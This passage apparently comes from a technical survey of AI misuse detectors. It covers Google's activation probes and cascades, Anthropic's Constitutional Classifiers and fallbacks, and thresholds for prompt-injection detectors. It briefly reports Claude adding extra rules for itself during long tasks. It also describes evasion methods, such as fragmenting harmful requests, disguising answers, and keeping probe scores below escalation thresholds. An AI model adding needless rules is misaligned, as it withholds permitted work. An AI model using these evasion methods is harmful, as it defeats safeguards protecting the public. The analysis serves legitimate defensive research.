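Each rate here is the average over the test sets of that kind. The paper's formula sums over the individual sets, which would give 4.2% for the selected probe, but the results table lists 2.64%. Averaging within each group first reproduces the published totals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had average rates of 11.5%, 16.9% and 0.5%, which gives the published 2.04%.

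The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because these are weights on rates, the cost ratio they imply depends on the base rate π:

C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π.

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, this is 0.1 × 999, so one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms. The table shows the cost ratio for these weights and for the earlier ones, which differed only in giving misses a weight of 1.

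| Base rate | Cost ratio with a miss weight of 5 | Cost ratio with a miss weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

With a miss weight of 5, a false alarm would count for more than a miss only if more than one prompt in 11 were an attack. Kramár and colleagues give no base rate with the weights, so readers cannot tell which row applies to Gemini's traffic.

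The low weight on hard negatives must also be converted into a penalty per error. Their false-alarm rate counts 25 times less than the ordinary one, and the researchers say that flagging them occasionally is acceptable. But suppose hard negatives make up 1% of all prompts. Flagging one is then penalised about four times as heavily as flagging an ordinary prompt, because a single error raises the false-alarm rate of such a small group much more. The penalty per error is lower for hard negatives only if they exceed about 4% of traffic. The validation set contained no hard negatives, so their weight affected the comparison between finished probes but not the choice of threshold.

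Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by saying that "true negatives are very rare". They probably meant true positives, since the argument requires attacks to be rare. A true negative is a harmless prompt that the detector correctly lets through, which is by far the most common outcome in ordinary traffic. They also give a separate reason for weighting false alarms heavily, which is that they want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt.

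Raising the miss weight from 1 to 5 lowers the likelihood-ratio threshold for flagging a prompt from 50 to 50 / 5 = 10, whatever the base rate.

### Raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5

Kramár and colleagues started with a miss weight of 1. That seemed to give few false alarms but extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They had also tried a hard limit on the false-alarm rate, similar to the Neyman-Pearson approach, but found it confusing because the measured error jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit.

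The table shows both sets of results for the selected probe, the design the researchers used for most of their further experiments.

| Test set | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| **Misses** | | |
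| Short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Published jailbreaks | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Automated red-teaming | 69.61% | 42.46% |

Misses on short attacks fell by about half, but false alarms more than tripled on both short ordinary prompts and short hard negatives. Some of these changes involve very few prompts. The percentages for short hard negatives are consistent with a set of 149 prompts, which would mean false alarms rose from 3 to 10.

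Suppose again that a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks, and that they resemble the short attacks and short ordinary prompts in this test. The higher weight reduces misses from 167 to 86 but increases false alarms from about 2,100 to about 7,000. At a cost ratio of 100, the total cost falls from about 18,800 to 15,600. The two weights have the same total cost at a ratio of about 60, which lies between the ratios of 20 and 100 that they imply at this base rate. Precision falls from 28% to 12%, so the higher weight would be harder to justify if people had to read every alert.

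If all the attacks resembled the automated red-teaming set, the higher weight would be the better choice at any cost ratio above about 18, though the probe would still miss more than 400 of the 1,000 attacks.

The researchers chose the seed again under each set of weights, so the two columns may describe different probes as well as different thresholds. The attention probe, a design that averages over the whole prompt, missed 1.65% of published jailbreaks with a miss weight of 1 and 2.40% with a weight of 5. Its seed must have changed, because a heavier weight on misses can only lower a given probe's threshold, and a lower threshold cannot add misses.

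The weights also affect whether the probe or the language model looks better. With a miss weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. With a miss weight of 1, the probe has the lower error, at 0.88% against Flash's 1.32%. Flash's answers were the same both times, since it returns a decision directly and has no threshold to adjust. The probe had a new threshold, and possibly a new seed, to suit each set of weights. Each classifier's two weighted errors cannot be compared with each other, because they come from different formulas.

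A threshold may also stop being right when the developer updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes whose thresholds stayed fixed through such updates. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. It changed little even when false-alarm rates shifted, so checking it missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them.

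### Averages and maxima on long prompts

If a score stops separating attacks from harmless prompts as the prompts get longer, changing the threshold cannot fix it. Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. So they looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

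The simplest design, a linear probe, scores each token and averages the scores. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 would make up only one part in 18,000 of that average, so the harmless code around it would almost completely determine the result. The linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens, where each token's weight is the exponential of a learned relevance score. For the 50 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight, each must count about 18,000 times as much as a typical token elsewhere in the prompt, so its relevance score must be higher by ln(18,000), or about 9.8. In a 500-token prompt, a gap of 2.2 would be enough. A probe trained only on short prompts is unlikely to learn the larger gap. In the test, the attention probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.0% on long ordinary prompts but missed 87.88%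 of long attacks.

The alternative is to use the highest-scoring token. In the researchers' MultiMax design, several sets of learned weights, called heads, each score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token could score high by chance, so false alarms rise with length.

When the researchers trained a probe with attention weights and then used the maximum at test time, it caught every long attack but flagged 43.97% of long ordinary prompts, compared with only 1.88% of short ones. A threshold that suited the maximum over a short prompt was much too low for the maximum over nearly a million tokens.

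| Probe | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Misses on long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, read out by maximum | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention, maximum over 10-token windows | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, and its weakness was misses. This contradicts their stated reason for introducing MultiMax, which is that the attention probe flags too many harmless long prompts. Their other explanation, that taking the maximum prevents a short harmful passage from being diluted, is consistent with the results.

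The selected probe combines the two approaches. It moves a 10-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average in each window, and uses the highest average as its score. Text outside a window doesn't enter its average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. A single odd token affects the score less than it would under a plain maximum, because it is averaged with its neighbours. With equal weights, one token scoring 10 among nine zeros gives an average of 1, while ten consecutive tokens each scoring 5 give an average of 5. A plain maximum would rank the first passage higher. The learned weights are not equal, so a single token can still carry more than a tenth of the weight in its window.

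This probe's errors on long prompts were close to those of the attention probe trained on long prompts, and it took less compute to train. Its false alarm rate was still higher on long prompts than on short ones (1.23% against 0.7%), as expected, since longer prompts contain more windows.

A probe's error rates depend on how it is trained as well as on how its final score is computed. When the researchers trained a probe on windows and then scored each prompt by its single highest-scoring token, it had only 1.85% false alarms and 1.73% misses on long prompts. Its overall error was slightly lower than the selected probe's, but they preferred the selected probe because its results varied much less from seed to seed.

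The researchers also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. The search started from an attention probe, but both of the designs they kept take a maximum over tokens instead. *Speculative Probing* (2026), a later study of monitoring that uses little compute, uses MultiMax as a baseline and describes it as the Google researchers' production-style probe.

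Studies of other detection problems suggest that the advantage of taking a maximum depends on text length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum outperformed the average in all six conditions when detecting false statements in language models' long answers. For one model, its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), where no text exceeded 512 tokens, reading only the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the average. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these figures can't show how many harmless long texts a given threshold would flag.

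### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the automated red-teaming attacks than the selected probe (20.65% against 42.46%), but flagged twice as many short hard negatives. Running Flash on every prompt also costs more than 10,000 times as much as running the probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade, in which the probe screens every prompt and sends some to Flash.

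The cascade has two thresholds. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower one and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Only prompts that score in between go to the language model, which makes the final decision. A high probe score therefore overrides any decision the language model might have made, whereas Anthropic's cascade sends high-scoring prompts on for a second check.

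The cost rule shows where the thresholds should lie. Suppose a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1, and ignore the price of the language-model call. Uncertain prompts probably resemble hard negatives more than ordinary traffic, so let the language model have Flash's rates on short attacks and short hard negatives, which are 8.58% misses and 14.09% false alarms. For a prompt with probability p of being an attack, the expected cost of asking the model is

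p × 0.0858 × 100 + (1 − p) × 0.1409.

This cost is lower than the cost of passing the prompt, 100p, when p is above about 0.15%, and lower than the cost of flagging it, 1 − p, when p is below about 9%. The probe should therefore decide alone outside that range. Without the model, it would have had to flag every prompt with p above 1%. The example assumes that the model's error rates are the same for every prompt in the range, which is unlikely, because a prompt that is hard for the probe to classify may be hard for the model too.

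The researchers chose their thresholds from data. They first tried a band of scores centred on the probe's normal threshold, but this treats both sides alike even if one kind of error is worse than the other. Their better method starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then moves groups of prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the group that adds the least weighted error per language-model call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong. Repeating this until the probe handles every prompt gives the lowest error the method can reach at each level of spending.

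An operator whose budget falls between two of these settings can choose randomly between them for each prompt. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a prompt until the random choice is favourable. They also show that the setting with the lowest error never needs randomisation.

At that setting, the cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than the 2.04% of Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens.

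The paper's main results put the share of prompts sent to Flash at 8%, but an appendix puts it at approximately 3% for the same setting. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending 8% would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and sending 3% about one thirty-third. A cost of one-fiftieth is possible with either figure if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

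The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues caution that most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the methods' apparent ranking may not be reliable. They also plotted the cascade's results at different thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter, but choosing the lowest point on such a curve makes the error look somewhat smaller than it would be on new prompts.

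The heavy weight on ordinary traffic adds to the uncertainty. The test included only 812 long ordinary prompts, and one more false alarm among them would raise the weighted error by about 0.05 percentage points. Two more would account for the difference between the selected probe, at 2.64%, and the final AlphaEvolve design, at 2.53%. When the researchers simulated repeating the selection from 100 seeds, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time.

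The probes' intervals show how much the result might change with another 100 seeds, while Flash's show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. To estimate the cascade's interval, the researchers treated its error as a weighted average of the probe's error and Flash's. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, that average would be about 2.6%, which is worse than Flash alone. The cascade can have a lower error than both the probe and Flash only because of which prompts it sends to Flash, and the approximation ignores that selection.

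The cascade also lets attacks that score below the lower threshold pass without a second check by Flash, the language model, even if Flash would have caught them. Lowering that threshold would send more of these attacks to Flash, along with many more harmless prompts, because most ordinary traffic has low scores.

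## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: escalating a high score before acting on it

In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether Anthropic's Claude models may answer. Google's cascade instead flags a prompt on the probe's score alone if that score is high enough. Anthropic published its design in January 2026. In its version from a year earlier, either of two classifiers could stop an answer on its own.

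### The 2025 version

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. They argue that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers at every step of a long process, so a single leaked answer does limited damage. In their simple model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. The harm from a miss here depends on how many other misses the attacker can combine it with, whereas the cost rule assigns each miss a fixed cost.

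The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and restricted content. A language model writes training examples from the rules, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak. They use these examples to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier scores the answer at every token as Claude writes it, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

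Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

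To reduce the refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, added more kinds of variation to the training examples and reset the thresholds. They also switched to smaller classifiers, which cost less to run. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The total false-alarm rate on single WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%.

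The revised system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computation. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. These figures are for a constitution that covers only chemical weapons. With one that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the same methods gave a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

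### Reading the answer together with the prompt

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two kinds of attack that got past the first design. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments that the model reassembles. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, so a classifier that sees only the answer does not flag it. Both exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers.

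Such attacks can make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. An attacker who evades detection may therefore get a worse answer than an unguarded model would give. But the gap between the two attack scores suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

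Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This took 50% more compute, so the researchers then built two systems that need less. The first, a two-stage cascade, screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends about 10% to a larger one. The second, the production version, screens exchanges with a probe on Claude's activations.

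The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate classifiers) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
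| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version (probe first) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

Anthropic ran the production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

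At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. Users in the other 54,500 escalated exchanges would receive an answer as usual. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused 110 times as many exchanges.

A false alarm at the first stage costs one run of the second classifier plus a small risk of a mistaken refusal. Suppose a miss costs 100, a mistaken refusal costs 1, and running the second classifier costs 0.001. Suppose also that the second stage catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless exchanges. For an exchange with probability p of being an attack, escalating is better than passing when

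p × 0.9 × 100 > (1 − p) × 0.01 + 0.001,

which is true when p is above about 0.012%. Without a second stage, the system should refuse only when p is above about 1%. Escalation therefore justifies a first-stage threshold about 80 times lower.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of their cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, because it had to limit refusals.

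The second stage cannot recover attacks that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 98%.

The savings depend on how often each classifier runs. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, screening every exchange with the first takes 0.33 units and checking 10% of them with the second adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The production version's probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all of its compute goes to the 5.5% of exchanges it escalates, or 0.055 units. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, as the researchers report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the production version would add roughly 1% to the cost of running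 Claude Opus 4.

### How the two scores combine

For an escalated exchange, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Cunningham and colleagues do not give the threshold for this score, so this example assumes it is zero. If the probe's logit is +4 (a probability of about 98%, taken at face value) and the classifier's is −6 (about 0.25%), the final score is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, and Claude answers despite the probe's high score. If the classifier's logit is −4 instead, the final score is 2.2 − 1.8 = +0.4, and the system refuses. The probe has slightly more weight, so the classifier's logit has to be below about −4.9 to cancel a probe logit of +4.

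The probe has no absolute override, but its score has no fixed upper limit, so a more extreme score can still outweigh the classifier. With the classifier at −6, any probe logit above about 4.9 leads to a refusal.

A high probe score is combined with a second classifier's score before the system acts, but a low one decides the outcome alone. Suppose the system escalates when the probe's logit exceeds −2. An exchange at −3 then passes without the second classifier running, even if that classifier would have given it +8. The weighted score would have been −1.65 + 3.6 = +1.95, enough for a refusal.

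An attacker can get through by keeping either the probe's score below the escalation threshold or the weighted score below the final threshold. The probe monitors the whole exchange, so the attack must stay below one threshold or the other until Claude has finished the harmful part of its answer.

### Smoothing the token scores

Because the probe runs while Claude is writing, each new token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spurious high score, a system that acted on any single high score would falsely flag about 2% of answers with 2,000 tokens.

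In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. A single odd token then has much less effect, as with the 10-token windows in Google's selected probe. The method relies on harmful content producing consistent evidence across neighbouring tokens.

Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in Anthropic's tests, and more attacks succeeded with much shorter or longer ones. A long window probably dilutes short harmful passages, much as averaging over the whole prompt did in Google's linear probe.

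In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead. It updates the previous average with each new token's score, so the system stores only one number between tokens. The researchers chose this for convenience and did not try training with it.

### Penalising confident false alarms

Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same ordinary chemistry question, and only one later turns to weapons. A standard loss trains the probe to score the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes its estimate there towards 50%. A probe that decides at every token would then flag many ordinary openings as suspicious.

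Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss at each position. If z_t is the smoothed logit at token t, its weight is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all scored positions and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A low-scoring opening has almost no weight beside a high-scoring passage later on. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless without a penalty, even if the exchange turns harmful.

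In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises any confident alarm. If 99 of 100 positions have a logit of −4 and one has +3, the high score receives about 92% of the weight and the total loss is about 2.8. With equal weights, the loss would be about 0.05, so the weighting makes it nearly 60 times as large.

The loss still penalises missed attacks, because the weights always add up to one. If every position in a harmful exchange scores −4, the loss is about 4.0. The probe can reduce the loss by giving some part of the exchange a high score, so it doesn't have to detect the attack from the first word.

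The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Using activations from all of the model's layers worked better than using fewer, and gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%. This was close to the larger external classifier's rate, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Refusing requests based on the probe alone would therefore block more harmless questions from scientists, the users most likely to ask questions that resemble CBRN attacks.

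### Why different errors help

Averaging two scores is most useful when their errors differ. If each score has an error variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two has a variance of

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two classifiers' scores reduces the variance by 35% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, and not at all when the classifiers always make the same mistakes.

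Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe correlated less with the external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. A likely reason is that the probe reads the activations of the model it guards, while the external classifiers process the text separately. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers.

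The researchers chose the weights that performed best on the test data, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well. The researchers measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it is less informative about false alarms. The probe and the classifier could still make the same mistakes on harmless chemistry questions.

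### Comparing refusal rates

Anthropic describes the production version's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the table gives 0.073% for the last generation, and the drop from that figure is about 32%.

The two figures for the older design come from different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations for a system with the chemical-weapons constitution and the looser limits on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.073% as a share of production queries in the first week after deployment, using their own version of the design, which had a CBRN constitution and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

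They do not explain the difference, but the stricter thresholds are probably part of it. Whether refusals are counted per query or per conversation may also matter. A conversation can contain many queries, and one refusal can be enough to count the whole conversation as refused, so the rate per query tends to be lower than the rate per conversation.

The table also shows more refusals for the production version than for the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. The systems ran on different traffic, so the gap may have causes other than the added probe. The probe clearly reduced the amount of computation, but the published rates don't support the idea that it also reduced false alarms.

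None of these rates measures precision, the share of flags that were correct. In its summary, Anthropic gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If one query in 10,000 is an attack and the system catches every attack, 100 of the 500 flags per million queries are correct, a precision of 20%. If one query in 100,000 is an attack, precision is at most 2%.

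### How much the red-teaming shows

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack obtained answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four systems.

With so few successes, chance could account for much of the ranking. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be 48% at that rate, and about 12% even at the last generation's rate. Real attempts are not independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and this weakens the comparison further.

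The tests also differed. The researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two-stage cascade, and the four systems guarded three different Claude models between them. For the cascade, no attack in the bounty programme got the model to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the production version may also depend on who tested it.

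All of the researchers work at Anthropic. They thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report the results of those attacks separately. All the red-teaming questions concerned CBRN weapons, so the results can't show how well the design detects other attacks, such as prompt injections.

### What happens after a flag

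Anthropic has since released more capable models whose classifiers cover far more than weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model in June. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model called Opus usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

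Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explain the fallbacks for different models. The table also includes the newest version of Fable, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers.

| Model | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
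|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |

For Opus 5 and 5.5, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning lead to an outright refusal. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when the model changes, and can choose to have the conversation pause instead. Programs that use the developer API receive a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

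Like Cloudflare's challenge, a fallback disrupts a harmless user less than a refusal would, so it can justify a lower threshold if it still prevents most of the damage. A developer who uses the API without a fallback faces the full disruption of a refusal, even though the threshold may be better suited to a fallback.

After a flag, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed may cause a flag. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including flagged biology requests. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and apply only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

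Vetted organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Such exemptions make sense under the threshold rule, because if vetting lowers the base rate of attacks in a group, the same suspicious request is weaker grounds for refusal when it comes from that group. Anthropic also says it considers signals of an account's trustworthiness for Opus 5 and 5.5.

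A flag can also lead to an investigation. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The classifiers flagged the request, and Claude refused it. The user, who was affiliated with a military research institute, then tried to reach less restricted models. Anthropic's responses to such cases included banning accounts and limiting suspicious ones to older models.

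Anthropic accepts a higher false-alarm rate for monitoring that doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering, for later review. On Fable 5, it catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time but not interrupt users.

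### Deliberate false alarms in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier. Blocked questions went to Opus, so even a biologist whose every question was blocked lost little compared with that delay.

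The choice implies that a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose one biology question in a million is part of a real attempt to make a weapon. Blocking a typical question is then worthwhile only if a miss does about a million times as much harm as a false alarm. That is conceivable for a biological weapon, particularly when a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model.

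In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with a more detailed list of permitted uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The new version still blocks dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons, along with a margin of questions that are very likely harmless. Anthropic says it is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. If so, retraining could remove false alarms with fewer extra misses than raising the threshold would. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use content, but does not report a miss rate in the post.

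Anthropic tightened a cybersecurity classifier after someone reported a way around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. This miss did little or no damage by itself. Blocking similar requests makes sense mainly as protection against more harmful uses of the same method, but it causes more false alarms for people doing defensive work.

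### Complaints about false alarms

At the June launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The January paper's much lower rate of 0.05% was per query, not per session, and covered only CBRN topics. If flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would give a session of 100 queries about a 5% chance of at least one flag.

Fewer than 5% of sessions can still involve many people. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million. If 18 million of them had one session each, a 5% rate would affect 900,000.

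The article quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session on his account. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files. Other users filed similar reports about harmless messages. These reports show that false alarms happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely report a detector that works.

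The effect on business is also hard to measure. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Fallbacks also caused trouble for people who test models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5 fell back to Opus in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch was not shown in the answer. Evaluators had to search a separate log to find out which answers came from Opus. Anyone who skipped this step would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

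Anthropic also briefly used safeguards that gave users no notice. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that they could alter Fable 5's answers to some questions about research on language models. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June, and its executive Edwin Arbus later said hiding them had been a mistake. A user who doesn't know a classifier has intervened can't report the false alarm or rephrase the request, and may trust a worse answer.

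Some later complaints may be unrelated to classifiers. Arbus attributed some of them to Claude's tendency to set extra rules for itself during long tasks and keep following them after they stop being useful. This may look like a false alarm to the user, but changing a classifier's threshold would not fix it.

By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. These percentages count both correct and mistaken blocks, so false alarms may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

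## Released prompt-injection detectors: attacks missed at a fixed threshold

Google and Anthropic build detectors for their own models and can test them on their own traffic. Other developers can download a detector that someone else trained, but they still have to choose its threshold. If they choose it using a public dataset, the threshold must also work on attacks that the dataset doesn't contain.

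### Choosing a threshold by its false-alarm rate

Jacob and colleagues objected to the default threshold of 0.5 because it treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally important. They proposed setting the threshold from a target false-alarm rate instead, and believed they were the first to do this for prompt-injection detectors.

At a threshold of 0.5, Meta's PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' benchmark and flagged 2.9% of the harmless inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced false alarms to about 1% but cut recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same false-alarm rate on its own data. Part of the gap may come from the labels. PromptGuard scores injections and jailbreaks separately, and Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score because Meta's developers told them it was closer to what the researchers meant by an injection.

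The table shows how the best target changes with the number of attacks, for a million prompts and a cost ratio of 100. It uses the four operating points that Jacob and colleagues measured for their own detector.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Total cost with 1,000 attacks | Total cost with 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 94.8% | 15,200 | 10,500 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 17,200 | 6,200 |
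| 0.1% | 65.3% | 35,700 | 4,500 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 53,000 | 5,700 |

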